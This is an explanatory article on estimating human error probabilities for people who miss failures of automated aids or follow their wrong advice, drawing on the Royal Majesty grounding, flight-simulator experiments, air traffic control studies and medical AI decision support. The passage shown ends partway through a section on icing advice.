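# Estimating human error probabilities for automation-bias omission and commission errors

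## What automation bias is and what a human error probability measures

Automation bias is the use of an automated aid's output instead of searching for information and weighing it oneself. The aid can be any system that alerts, classifies, diagnoses or recommends while a person makes the decision, such as a stall warning in a cockpit, software that marks suspicious spots on a mammogram, or a chatbot that suggests a diagnosis. When the aid fails, the person can make an omission error, which is missing an event because the aid did not flag it, or a commission error, which is following the aid's advice or alert when it is wrong. Psychologists have studied both since the 1990s, at first mostly in aviation.

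In a separate tradition that grew up around nuclear power, safety engineers quantify human failure. Their basic measure is the human error probability (HEP), which is the number of errors divided by the number of opportunities for that error under stated conditions. An HEP of 0.01 for misreading a gauge means one misreading per hundred readings. For automation bias, only occasions when the aid was wrong or did not signal a real event count as opportunities.

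### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On June 9, 1995, the passenger ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston with 1,509 people aboard. *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, reconstructs the voyage. About 52 minutes after departure, the GPS antenna cable had come loose enough that the receiver lost its satellite data. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which calculates position from heading and speed without accounting for wind or current. Its display marked the change with two codes, SOL and DR, but the autopilot's software could not detect it. Wind and sea pushed the ship steadily west-southwest, and the following night it ran aground on a shoal off Nantucket Island, about 17 miles from where the officers thought they were. No one was injured. Damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

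The bridge's alarm for bad position data never sounded. It compared the GPS position with one that the autopilot calculated by dead reckoning, and went off when the two differed by more than 200 meters. Once the GPS receiver was also dead reckoning, both positions came from the same heading and speed inputs, so they agreed almost exactly even though both were wrong. The officers plotted a fix on the chart every hour, as the master required, but they took the coordinates from the GPS, so the plotting could not reveal the error. A separate radio-navigation receiver, the Loran-C, gave the ship's true position at the grounding site. Regularly comparing the GPS position with the Loran-C position should have exposed the error.

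The officers made an omission error when they missed the loss of satellite data because the alarm did not alert them to it. On the last evening, the chief officer made something closer to a commission error. He saw a radar target about when and where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes, and assumed it was that buoy without checking by eye. He later explained that the displays had made checking seem unnecessary. The target was probably another buoy, which marked a wreck some 17 miles west of the lanes.

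The NTSB had seen crews rely on a warning in this way before. In 1987 a Northwest Airlines crew crashed near Detroit while trying to take off with the aircraft in the wrong configuration. The crew had apparently relied on the configuration warning system instead of checking the flaps and slats themselves. In both accidents, the crew's main check was a warning that designers had meant as a backup.

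Accident investigations like these show that a failure can happen and how, but they do not give its probability, because each records one failure and not the number of opportunities for it. The Royal Majesty's GPS had been reliable for three and a half years, and when it had failed before, the alarm had sounded. Estimating an HEP for the omission error would require counting every occasion when the position data went bad and the alarm stayed silent, including those that produced no accident report because somebody noticed in time.

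### From a failure to a probability

Human reliability analysis is the engineering practice of estimating human error probabilities. *Task Decomposition in Human Reliability Analysis* (Boring and Joe, 2014) divides it into three phases. Analysts first identify the possible errors and what contributes to them, then add the errors to a risk model of the whole system alongside the hardware failures, and finally give each error a probability with uncertainty bounds.

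Human errors enter the risk model as human failure events. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) defines a human failure event as a basic event in which a component, system or function fails or becomes unavailable because a person did nothing or did the wrong thing. Many human errors are not human failure events, because someone corrects them or they do not affect the outcome. The human error probability (HEP) is the probability that analysts assign to a human failure event.

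A human failure event can be a node in a fault tree, which works backward from an accident to the combinations of failures that could produce it. It can also be a branch in an event tree, which works forward from an initial fault. For the Royal Majesty, an event tree would begin with the loss of satellite data, and the frequency of groundings from that cause would be a product of four terms:

frequency of grounding = (frequency of GPS loss) × P(alarm silent, given GPS loss) × P(officers miss the loss, given a silent alarm) × P(no later cue corrects them, given that they missed it)

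The third term is the HEP for the omission error. The fourth term covers recovery, which the crew had chances to make. Lookouts reported lights that did not belong on the intended route, and the second officer took no action. The crew had also left the depth alarm at 0 meters, the harbor setting. At the usual 3 meters, it would have sounded several times before the grounding, possibly as early as 40 minutes before it.

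Each probability in the product is conditional on what came before it. The same confidence in the position display can make both the original check and the later recovery fail, so an analyst who treats the two as independent will underestimate the product. Boring and Joe describe a European benchmark exercise, published in 1989, in which several teams analyzed the same human failure event. Some teams split it into finer steps and arrived at lower HEPs. The organizers judged these HEPs unrealistically low because the teams had not accounted well for the dependence between the steps.

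A performance shaping factor is a condition that raises or lowers the HEP, such as training, workload, time pressure or display layout. Many methods start from a nominal HEP, a tabulated value for a type of task, and adjust it for the factors present. In the NRC's IDHEAS-ECA method, analysts break an action into detection, understanding, decisionmaking, execution, and coordination between teams, then calculate the HEP from the ways each can fail and the factors that influence those failures. An omission error fits best under detection. A commission error belongs under understanding or decisionmaking, because the person has noticed the situation but judged it wrongly.

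Evidence for HEPs comes from plant operations, simulators, experiments and expert judgment. It is often sparse, and dividing errors by opportunities is then misleading, because seeing no errors in ten opportunities does not mean the HEP is zero. In these cases analysts use Bayesian updating, which the NRC describes as starting from a prior estimate, such as an industry-wide figure, and revising it with local observations. The result can be a probability distribution over the HEP, which represents the uncertainty better than a single figure.

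Research on automation bias and human reliability analysis both use the words "omission" and "commission", but with different meanings. In human reliability analysis, an error of omission is a failure to perform a required task, and an error of commission is performing the task incorrectly or performing an extra one that does harm. If a doctor accepts an aid's wrong advice to withhold a drug, this is a commission error in the automation-bias sense, because the doctor followed bad advice, but an omission in the human reliability sense, because the patient did not get the drug. An analyst who overlooks the difference may apply a probability for forgetting a step to a decision to trust a machine.

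Errors of commission, in the human reliability sense, have long been harder to model than errors of omission. Boring and Joe point out that an analyst can read through a procedure and list the steps an operator might skip, but cannot easily list everything else the operator might do. An aid makes the problem somewhat smaller, because the wrong actions of most interest are the ones the aid can recommend, which an analyst can usually list.

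### Automation bias and automation complacency

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term automation bias in 1996. They described it as using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement", or mental shortcut, for vigilant information seeking and processing. In *Automation*, a final report to NASA, Skitka defines the two errors that follow from it. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because an automated aid failed to detect it. They make a commission error when they follow an automated directive without checking it against other available information, or despite information that contradicts it.

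Both definitions assume that the person could have known the automation was wrong. If no other information was available, following wrong advice is hardly a bias. It can still be a human failure event, because the required function failed. The analyst therefore has to state which situation an estimate covers.

The definition has carried over to AI with little change. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes automation bias as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information. It reports that evidence of this bias in tasks done with generative AI has accumulated since January 2025.

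Research on automation complacency grew out of a different kind of experiment, which Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh set out in 1993. A participant does several tasks at once, such as keeping a target centered with a joystick and managing a fuel system, while automation monitors a set of gauges and corrects faults. Occasionally the automation fails to correct one. The researchers measure complacency as how much less often participants catch these faults than when they handle the gauges themselves.

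Complacency concerns monitoring under multitask load, and researchers measure it by comparison with manual control. Automation-bias experiments usually supply a recommendation or a prompt and count the responses when it is wrong or missing, sometimes without an unaided group. Both literatures cover omission errors, so a missed gauge fault could appear in either, but the complacency experiment also shows how many faults people would have missed without the automation.

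### Why people rely on a failing aid

Researchers have proposed three causes of automation bias. People tend to choose the option that requires the least thought, and reading a recommendation takes less effort than checking the instruments. They may believe that the aid analyzes the situation better than they can. They may also feel less responsible for a task they share with a machine, much as people often work less hard in a group than alone.

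Some evidence supports the roles of effort and belief. Bengio and colleagues cite a randomized experiment in which 2,784 participants used AI suggestions to annotate material. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favorably. The testimony of the Royal Majesty's officers also suggested that they thought the GPS was better than the ship's other position instruments.

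Belief in the aid's superiority cannot fully explain automation bias, though. In one of Skitka's experiments, students performed simulated flight tasks with a monitoring aid. They often followed the aid's wrong directives, even though they knew that their gauges were always accurate and that the aid was not. In a questionnaire afterward, they rated the aid, on average, as less reliable than it was.

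In 2010 Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued that complacency and automation bias are overlapping results of how people allocate attention. When automation works well and other tasks compete, people shift attention away from the raw information behind the aid's output. This usually does no harm until the aid fails, so they keep doing it. People can also look at information without taking it in. The Royal Majesty's officers repeatedly read coordinates off the same unit that displayed SOL and DR, apparently without taking in the codes. On this account, a person can make a commission error even after looking at the instrument that contradicts the aid.

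Missing an aid's failure does not prove that a person was paying too little attention. The psychologist Neville Moray raised this objection to the idea of complacency. If an aid almost never fails, a busy person should check it only rarely, and even someone who checks at the best rate will miss some failures. This hardly matters for an HEP, which includes misses whether or not the person behaved sensibly. It matters more for lowering the HEP, because telling people to look harder will achieve little if they already check about as often as the odds justify.

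### Four outcomes, and how an average can mislead

The aid can be right or wrong, and the person can go along with it or not, which gives four outcomes.

| | The person goes along with the aid | The person does not |
|---|---|---|
| The aid is right | Correct reliance | Override error: rejecting or ignoring a correct alert or correct advice |
| The aid is wrong | Commission error after a wrong alert or wrong advice; omission error if the aid failed to flag a real event | The person catches the aid's failure |

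Measures that make people generally more skeptical of the aid tend to reduce omission and commission errors but increase override errors.

The bottom row simplifies what can happen when the advice is wrong. A person who rejects wrong advice can still settle on a different wrong answer, and a person who agrees with it might have made the same mistake alone. Skitka treated commission errors as logically possible only with an aid, which is reasonable for the simulated flight tasks because accurate gauges gave participants no reason to take the wrong action that the aid suggested. But a radiologist can mistake healthy tissue for a tumor without any software. To know how many errors the aid has added in judgments of that kind, analysts need an unaided baseline, the error rate on the same cases when people work without the aid.

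An aid can add errors and still improve performance overall. In Skitka's experiment the students with the aid gave more correct responses in total than the students without it, and they also missed more of the events that the aid failed to announce. The arithmetic is simple. If the aid is right on a share r of cases, and people err at rate a when it is right and at rate b when it is wrong, then

aided error rate = r × a + (1 − r) × b

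In an invented example, people working alone get 10% of cases wrong, whether or not the aid would get them right. The aid is right 95% of the time. People using it err on 4% of the cases it gets right and 50% of the cases it gets wrong. In 1,000 cases, people alone make 100 errors. People with the aid make 38 errors on the 950 cases it gets right and 25 on the 50 it gets wrong, for a total of 63. The aid reduces total errors by 37, but it adds 20 errors on the 50 cases it gets wrong, where people alone would have made only 5.

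The HEP for going along with the aid's failures is at most 25 out of 50 in this example, not 25 out of 1,000. The first figure is the right one for a risk model that already includes the probability that the aid fails, because using the second would count that probability twice. Errors also differ in how much harm they do. If the 50 failures include the rare dangerous event that the operator bought the aid to catch, the harm from missing it may outweigh the benefit of 37 fewer errors overall.

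## Defining and counting the two failure events

An aid can fail by staying silent about a real event or by giving wrong advice, so automation bias needs two HEPs, each conditional on one kind of failure:

HEP(omission) = P(person misses the event | the event is present and the aid is silent)

HEP(commission) = P(person acts on the advice | the advice is wrong)

These conditions determine the denominators. One opportunity for an omission error is one real event that the aid did not flag, faced by one person. One opportunity for a commission error is one wrong alert or recommendation shown to one person.

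In the risk model, the two HEPs multiply different quantities:

omission errors per year = (real events per year) × P(aid silent | real event) × HEP(omission)

commission errors per year = (wrong alerts or recommendations per year) × HEP(commission)

Only the last term, the HEP, has to be estimated from data on people. The earlier terms describe the aid and its surroundings, and an engineer can estimate them from test data or service records.

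### The student experiment, with and without an aid

An experiment by Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick provides numbers for both events. The trade publication Aviation Today described it as the first direct comparison of cockpit tasks done with and without a computer's help.

Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated trials of a little over eight minutes. Half of the students had a monitoring aid and half did not. They had to keep a target centered with a joystick, press a button whenever their aircraft's symbol passed a waypoint on a map, and press other buttons when one gauge entered its red zone or three did at once. The session contained 100 such events. The aid gave correct directions for 88, gave no prompt for six, and gave directions that conflicted with the gauges or the map for the other six.

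Skitka counted an omission error only if the student did not respond at all. Pressing the wrong button still showed that the student had noticed something. A commission error was a response that matched the aid's wrong directive. The averages per student give the following rates:

- omission with the aid: 2.44 / 6 = 0.41
- omission without the aid, on the same six events: 0.18 / 6 = 0.03
- excess over the unaided baseline: 0.41 − 0.03 = 0.38
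- ratio of aided to unaided: 2.44 / 0.18 = about 14
- commission: 3.92 / 6 = 0.65

Commission has no measured baseline, since the students without an aid received no directives to follow.

Skitka's report also gives the aided students' accuracy on the six unannounced events as 65%, which is probably the commission rate put in the wrong sentence. The students missed an average of 2.44 of the six events, so their accuracy was at most 59%. The lenient scoring cannot explain the gap, because counting wrong responses as errors would only lower accuracy. The totals in the same report confirm the 2.44 figure. Aided students averaged 83.03 correct responses on the 88 ordinary events and 88.67 on all 100, and the difference of 5.64 is exactly the 3.56 unannounced events they caught plus the 2.08 wrong directives they did not follow. Aviation Today's account of the version published in 1999 also gives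 41% for omissions.

The unaided figure is less reliable than the aided one. An average of 0.18 across 40 students is about seven misses in 240 opportunities. With five misses the ratio would have been nearly 20, and with ten it would have been just under 10, while the excess would barely have changed. The unaided students also failed to respond correctly to 18% of the 88 ordinary events, a much higher rate than for the six critical events. Scoring may explain part of this difference, but the critical events may also have been unusually easy to notice.

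### Why a pooled rate cannot enter a risk model

Counting both kinds of error, the aided students erred on average on 6.36 of the 12 occasions when the aid failed. The resulting pooled "automation bias rate" of 0.53 holds only for an aid that misses events exactly as often as it gives wrong directives. If an aid in service missed nine events for every wrong directive, the students' separate omission and commission rates would give 4.3 human errors per ten aid failures, while the pooled rate would predict 5.3. If the aid gave nine wrong directives for every missed event, the separate rates would give 6.3.

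Even if the total were correct, omission and commission errors would lead to different accidents. A missed engine fire and the needless shutdown of a healthy engine belong on different branches of the event tree, with different consequences and chances of recovery.

Dividing by all 100 events is worse because the result, 0.06, would fall further with a more reliable aid even if people responded to each failure the same way.

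### The same words in human reliability analysis

Human reliability analysis defines omission and commission errors by what the person did, not by what the aid displayed, and errors defined this way can share a denominator. *Simulator Data Analysis to Inform Digitalized Environment Impacts on Human Reliability* (Park, Boring and Ulrich, 2024) reports that Korean reactor operators training in simulators had 2,762 opportunities to perform a simple control action, such as closing a valve. They left the action out 34 times and did it wrongly three times. An analyst can add these to get 37 failures in 2,762 opportunities, or 0.013, because they are two ways of failing at the same task. Automation-bias omission and commission errors arise on different occasions, so adding them this way makes no sense.

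The omission and commission labels can also swap completely. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) had 120 medical students prescribe from lists that each contained one drug the patient should not receive. In some scenarios the software raised no alert for the dangerous drug and a false alert for a safe one.

| What the student did | Automation-bias sense | Human reliability sense |
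|---|---|---|
| Prescribed the dangerous drug after no alert | Omission | Commission: a wrong action |
| Withheld the safe, needed drug after a false alert | Commission | Omission: a required action not taken |

The same swap happens whenever someone follows wrong advice that no action is needed. The safest label for a human failure event therefore includes both the failed function and the aid's failure, for example "patient does not receive a needed drug, given a false alert".

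Lyell and colleagues' use of "omission" can mislead anyone who reuses their numbers. They apply the term to students who prescribed the dangerous drug despite a correct alert, which happened in 8.3% of scenarios with working software. Those are override errors and don't belong in either HEP.

### Hard cases

Some aids label every case, such as software that marks each scan "normal" or "abnormal". A doctor who agrees with a wrong "normal" has missed a disease that the aid did not flag, but has also followed wrong advice. This is a commission error under the definitions above, because the aid's label was wrong.

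The distinction matters if people treat an explicit all-clear differently from silence, and Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, found some evidence that they do. Student volunteers searched 300 mammograms, 30 of which contained a cancer that the researchers had edited in. The software flagged 20 of the cancers. On the other ten, some groups saw no message, and others saw "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely". The groups that saw a message on every image missed more cancers, and their miss rates differed more between flagged and unflagged cancers. The evidence is limited because no group worked without the aid, and because one of the groups with silent software missed more of the cancers marked "Cancer Likely" than of the unmarked ones, which the researchers could not explain. Even so, an omission HEP measured with a silent aid is a poor substitute for data on an aid that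 issues all-clears.

A prompt in the wrong place on an image with a real tumor is both a miss and a false alarm. The reader can overlook the tumor, an omission error, and accept the marked healthy tissue as a tumor, a commission error. Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, tested this case with people they had trained to spot masses in mammograms. On images that contained a mass, a red box marked it 60% of the time, marked another spot 20% and was absent 20%. In the first experiment, the 40 participants missed the most masses when the box was in the wrong place.

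The true miss rate was probably even higher. Participants reported whether a mass was present and, if so, whether it was cancerous or benign, but not where it was. Anyone who mistook the boxed tissue for the mass therefore answered "present" and scored a hit. That may count as success if the function in the risk model is to call the patient back for more tests, but if the function is to biopsy the right tissue, the analyst has to count opportunities by location.

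If alerts can come late, the analyst has to state a deadline for them. The gauges in Skitka's experiment returned to normal after ten seconds, so an alert at the twelfth second would have been useless. If even a prompt response takes four seconds, an alert at the eighth second is also too late. A workable rule is to treat the aid as silent whenever its alert comes too late for a prompt response to succeed. An omission error then means that the person did not notice the event unprompted while there was still time to act.

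People using an aid also make errors that they would have made without it. Lyell and colleagues' students missed 49% of the dangerous prescriptions when they had no decision support, and 78% when the software failed to flag them. More than half of the misses with the software might therefore have happened anyway. These misses still belong in the HEP, because the patient gets the dangerous drug whatever the cause. An analyst should leave them out only when estimating how much harm the aid's failure adds.

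### Which measures can serve as an HEP

Of the measures that studies report, only the raw error rate on the aid's failures is an HEP as it stands. The excess and the ratio describe how far that rate departs from unaided performance. They can rank the same experiments differently:

| | Flight students, omission | Medical students, omission | Medical students, commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided baseline | 0.03 | 0.49 | 0.07 |
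| Raw rate when the aid failed | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Excess | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| Ratio | 14 | 1.6 | 8.7 |

The medical students' raw omission rate was almost twice that of the flight students. Their excess was somewhat lower and their ratio far lower, mostly because the flight students very rarely missed an event when working alone.

An analyst who has a baseline for a new system can add an excess from another study or multiply by a ratio from one, but both methods assume that the borrowed figure applies to the new system. A ratio often cannot apply because the result would exceed 1. For example, multiplying the medical students' baseline of 0.49 by the flight students' ratio of 14 gives nearly 7, which is impossible for a probability. Adding the flight students' excess instead gives 0.87, which is possible but higher than the 0.78 that Lyell and colleagues observed.

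The meaning of a drop in accuracy depends on what is being compared. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists were given suggestions while assigning mammograms to diagnostic categories. Inexperienced readers were correct on 79.7% of images when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. This 60-point drop combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from right ones, so it does not measure how much worse readers did than they would have unaided. The 80% error rate on wrong suggestions is more useful, but it is only an upper limit for the commission HEP, because a reader can reject the suggested category and choose a different wrong one.

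Other researchers compare the same people before and after they see the aid's output. In the radiography study *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, accuracy fell by 4.8 percentage points when the AI was wrong, and by 9.6 points among students. These are net changes, so people who corrected themselves offset people who abandoned a correct answer. People who were wrong both before and after do not affect the figures, so the error rate after wrong output could be several times larger than the drop in accuracy.

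Counting negative consultations, in which a person changes a correct initial answer to a wrong one after seeing the aid's output, avoids the canceling. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. An answer was correct if it fell on the same side of a 25% threshold as the true value. The experts made 38 negative consultations in 560 aided assessments, or 7%.

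That denominator includes every image on which the AI was right, where a negative consultation was impossible. As a hypothetical example, if the AI had been wrong on five of the 20 images, the same 38 errors would be 27% of 140 opportunities. Rosbach and colleagues note that their 7% falls within the 6% to 11% that an earlier review found in other medical specialties, but the agreement means little unless the aids in those studies were wrong about equally often. Some experts may also have crossed the threshold because their estimates varied from day to day, and measuring how many did would require a second unaided round.

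With the right denominator, negative consultation can still help to build an HEP. For a judgment with two possible answers,

HEP(commission) = (1 − u) × n + u × s

where u is the unaided error rate, n is the share of people who switch to the wrong answer after starting with the right one, and s is the share who stay wrong after starting wrong. The formula also works backward. If every medical student who would have withheld the safe drug anyway also did so after the false alert, s is 1, and n comes to 0.61. With so low a baseline, n and the HEP of 0.64 are close. In harder tasks they can be far apart.

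### Repeated trials on the same person

Skitka reports commission errors for 39 aided students, each of whom received six wrong directives. That makes 153 errors in 234 opportunities. If the 234 were independent, the 95% interval around 0.65 would run from 0.59 to 0.71. But some people are more inclined than others to follow an aid, so one response from a student helps to predict the next. The distribution shows this:

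| Wrong directives followed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students observed | 1 | 2 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 9 | 9 |
| Students expected if all responses were independent | 0.1 | 0.8 | 3.6 | 9.0 | 12.8 | 9.7 | 3.0 |

Nine students followed every wrong directive, compared with the three expected if their responses were independent. Ten followed two or fewer, compared with an expected four or five.

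The variance between students is 2.2 times what independence implies. Statisticians call this factor the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of opportunities per person and ρ is the correlation between two responses from the same person, about 0.24 here. Dividing 234 by 2.2 gives the equivalent of about 107 independent opportunities, which widens the interval to 0.56 to 0.74. More directives per student would not have narrowed it much, because at this correlation 39 students provide the equivalent of at most about 165 independent opportunities, however many trials each completes.

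Omission errors seem to cluster at least as much. In the group's later experiment on crews and training, the variance in omission errors was 2.6 times what it would be if the errors were independent. Applying the same factor to the 0.41 estimate gives an interval of roughly 0.3 to 0.5.

Published intervals often ignore the dependence between observations from the same person or crew. Park and colleagues estimate an HEP of 0.0015, with an upper bound of 0.0057, from 334 occasions on which operators read a value without error. The calculation treats all 334 as independent, although they come from a limited number of crews. Lyell and colleagues were more careful. They tested for significance only within single conditions, because each student contributed several scenarios to the pooled rates.

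Clustering also matters when one person faces several failures of the aid. A student in Skitka's study who had followed one wrong directive had a 73% chance of following any other, compared with 51% for a student who had rejected one. The chance of following two was therefore 0.48, higher than the 0.43 expected if the errors were independent and each had the overall probability of 0.65. A control room with four operators could easily have an error rate well above or below the average.

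The wrong directives are a sample, just as the students are. Every student faced the same six, two of each of three kinds, and the interval of 0.56 to 0.74 describes how other students would respond to those six. A directive that is harder to check against the gauges could have a rate outside that interval, and testing more students on the same six would not show this.

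## Error rates of pilots, air traffic controllers and drone operators

In Skitka's first experiment, each student with an aid faced six events that the aid missed and six wrong directives from it. Experimenters who recruit professionals can seldom repeat failures this often, because a pilot who has just caught one false fire warning will distrust the next. They usually stage one to three failures per person, which is closer to what happens in service but yields very little data. If the true HEP is near 0.5 and each person faces one failure, estimating it to within 0.1 takes about 96 people, but aviation experiments often have 20 to 30.

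### Shutting down the wrong engine

Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, compared paper and electronic checklists in a NASA flight simulator. Professional crews received conflicting signs of an engine fire during takeoff. An electronic checklist that sensed the aircraft's condition directed crews using it to shut down engine 1, but the engine instruments showed that engine 1 was recovering and that engine 2 was more badly damaged. Of the crews with this checklist, 75% shut down engine 1, compared with 25% of the crews with a paper checklist.

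The crews with the paper checklist provide a baseline, which is rare in studies of commission errors. The error probability for crews with the electronic checklist was 0.50 higher, or three times the baseline. These crews also discussed less information before they decided, so the electronic checklist seems to have cut their search for information short.

These percentages mean little without the number of crews. If the checklist made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large almost half the time with four crews in each group (three against one), but only about 4% of the time with twelve in each group (nine against three).

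Mosier, Palmer and Degani also had some crews carry out the steps from memory. They concluded that memorized steps, like automated checklists, discourage crews from gathering information. This conclusion is relevant to the best-known result on commission errors in aviation, which also involved an engine fire.

### A false fire warning

*Automation bias* describes a 1998 experiment in which Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had 25 airline pilots fly alone in a simplified simulator of a "glass" cockpit, where screens replace most of the dials. At one point a message on the alerting display reported an engine fire, but the engine's readings were normal and there were no other signs of fire. Every pilot who received the message shut the engine down.

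Afterward, 67% of the pilots remembered at least one other sign of fire that had not been present. Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, calls this a phantom memory. The pilots used the signs they remembered to justify the shutdown, and the same thing happened in a later experiment with two-person crews.

The pilots reported these memories only after the flight. They may have misread the panel at the time, or they may have acted on the message alone and filled in the rest later. An instruction to verify might help a pilot who never looked, but it would achieve little with one who believes that the warning light is on, because that pilot thinks they have already cross-checked.

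A rate of 100% in a small group does not make the HEP 1. When all n people err, the exact 95% binomial interval runs from a lower limit up to 1, where

lower limit = 0.025^(1/n)

The lower limit of the interval is the HEP at which n errors out of n would happen only 2.5% of the time. The value of n is slightly uncertain because no whole number of pilots out of 25 rounds to 67%, but 16 out of 24 and 14 out of 21 both do, so at least one pilot probably never faced the event. The interval is 0.86 to 1 for 24 pilots and 0.84 to 1 for 21. An analyst who needs a single figure could use the Jeffreys prior, a standard noninformative prior, which gives 0.98 for 24 errors out of 24.

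As in the student experiment, the interval applies only to other people who face the same failure. For estimating the share of false warnings that would fool most pilots, the sample size is one warning, and the same formula gives an interval of 0.025 to 1. The students' average of 0.65 over six wrong directives shows that commission rates can be well below 1 even when people often follow the aid.

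### Was shutting the engine down unreasonable?

Airlines train pilots to react quickly to an engine fire. According to PRISM's *Cockpit Checklist Fundementals* (2023), a research brief from an aviation safety consultancy, it is among the most common emergencies for which crews memorize actions, usually one to three per emergency. The costs are also lopsided. An airliner can fly on one engine, while an unattended fire can destroy it. If shutting down the engine deals with the fire, a pilot who weighs only these two costs should do so when

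P(fire) × cost of ignoring a real fire > (1 − P(fire)) × cost of losing a healthy engine

If ignoring a real fire is 50 times as bad as losing a healthy engine, the pilot should shut the engine down whenever the probability of fire exceeds about 2%. Suppose that half of all such messages are genuine, and that one real fire in 100 produces no sign except the message. When the message is the only sign, the probability of fire is then about 1%, and the pilot should keep the engine running. If one real fire in 20 produces no other sign, the probability is nearly 5%, and the pilot should shut it down. These numbers are invented, but small changes in them reverse the answer, and a pilot in the cockpit could not have known them precisely.

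The simulator may also have affected the decision. Mosier notes that cues such as smoke and sounds can be critical in diagnosing a fault. A simplified simulator does not reproduce the smell and vibration of a real aircraft, so the absence of these cues was less reassuring than it would be in flight. Mosier also describes a later experiment in which pilots who encountered conflicting information checked more of it and took longer to reach a diagnosis. Under time pressure, they searched less thoroughly and their diagnoses were less accurate.

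The pilots could, however, have reduced the engine to idle and watched it. In a questionnaire after the flight, they indicated that a message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire, and that idling the engine would be safer than shutting it down. Shutting it down was therefore a mistake by their own standards, though hardly a reckless one.

The shutdown counts as an error in the HEP either way, but the circumstances matter when an analyst wants to use the rate elsewhere. A value near 1 is plausible when a false alarm calls for a memorized, urgent response and ignoring a real alarm could be fatal. It is a poor guide to error rates when a person has time to consider the advice.

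### Commands the automation did not carry out

The pilots in the 1998 experiment also had three opportunities for omission errors. The automation loaded a wrong altitude, failed to carry out a heading change properly, and loaded a wrong radio frequency, each time without an alert. On average, pilots missed about 55% of these failures. The rates for the separate events differ, and small counts out of 24 or 25 pilots reproduce them:

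| Failure | Share of pilots who missed it | Matching count | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong altitude loaded | 44% | 11 of 25 | 0.24 to 0.65 |
| Heading change not carried out properly | 48% | 12 of 25 | 0.28 to 0.69 |
| Wrong radio frequency loaded | 71% | 17 of 24 | 0.49 to 0.87 |

The radio frequency event was the least dangerous of the three, and it raises the average. An analyst modeling a collision with terrain or another aircraft should use the altitude or heading figure instead of the 55% average. Even these figures are rough, since each comes from one event.

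No group flew without the automation, so the experiment cannot show how many of the misses the automation caused. Such a baseline would be hard to define, because mistyping an altitude by hand is a different error from failing to notice that a machine loaded it wrongly. Gauge monitoring allows a cleaner comparison. In 2001 Scott Galster and Raja Parasuraman found that general aviation pilots detected fewer engine malfunctions with an automated alerting system than when they monitored the engine themselves while doing other flight tasks. Experience in real aircraft evidently does not remove the effect seen in students.

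Pilots also miss much of what automation does signal. An autopilot has many modes, such as holding an altitude or following a programmed descent, and a green box briefly highlights each change of mode on the pilot's main display. AeroSafety World (2008) quotes Boeing researchers as reporting that 30% to 40% of these changes go undetected. This makes miss rates of 44% and 48% for unannounced failures look less surprising, but it is not a rate of missed failures, because most mode changes are routine. It is also not an omission rate in the automation-bias sense, because the automation displayed the change.

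Confusion about modes can cause accidents in which the automation works as designed. Mosier cites the Airbus A320 that crashed near Strasbourg in 1992. The pilots apparently intended to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but the autopilot was in a mode where the same setting, "–33", meant 3,300 feet per minute. The crew did not notice the dangerous descent, but the autopilot was doing what they had selected. The case should therefore not count as an opportunity for an omission error unless the analyst defines the aid to include a monitor that should have warned them.

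Accident records confirm that missing and unhelpful alerts matter in actual operations. Mumaw's *Analysis of alerting system failures in commercial aviation accidents* reviewed 46 accidents between 1998 and 2014. In the vast majority, the crew either received no alert about the hazard or received one that did not help them enough. Neither this review nor the Royal Majesty investigation can be used to calculate an error probability.

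### Controllers and a silent conflict probe

Air traffic controllers use, or may soon use, conflict probes, which predict several minutes ahead whether two aircraft will come too close together. In 2005 Ulla Metzger and Parasuraman had controllers handle simulated traffic with and without a probe. In one scenario the probe missed a conflict, and controllers were more likely to detect that conflict when they worked without the probe.

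Metzger and Parasuraman also recorded the controllers' eye movements. Those who missed the conflict while using the probe had looked at the radar display less often than controllers did when working manually. This fits Parasuraman and Manzey's attention account of automation bias. These controllers may have needed only to look more, unlike the Royal Majesty's officers, who looked at the right display but didn't take in its codes. Fewer glances may not have caused the misses, however, since controllers who were struggling for some other reason could also have scanned less.

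The comparison with manual work is valuable for estimating an HEP, but having only one automation failure is a limitation. A conflict between two aircraft on obviously converging paths is easier to spot than one between a climbing aircraft and a level one, so an error rate from one traffic pattern may be far off for the patterns that a real conflict probe is likely to miss.

### Wrong advice about icing

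Ice can build up on an aircraft's wing or tailplane, and the stalls it can cause require nearly opposite responses. A pilot lowers the nose and adds power to recover from a wing stall, but pulls back and may reduce power to recover from a tailplane stall. Mistaking one stall for the other can make the problem worse.

In 2001 Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder tested 27 pilots in simulated icing encounters. Pilots stalled in 30% of encounters without an aid, 18% with an accurate aid and 89% with an inaccurate one.

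| Condition | Stall rate | Change from unaided |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | 0.30 | |
| Accurate aid | 0.18 | −0.12 |
| Inaccurate aid | 0.89 | +0.59 |

The harm from a wrong diagnosis is about five times the benefit from a correct one. If these rates held whatever the aid's reliability, the aid would reduce stalls only if it was right in more than 83% of encounters, because

0.18r + 0.89(1 − r) < 0.30 when r > 0.83

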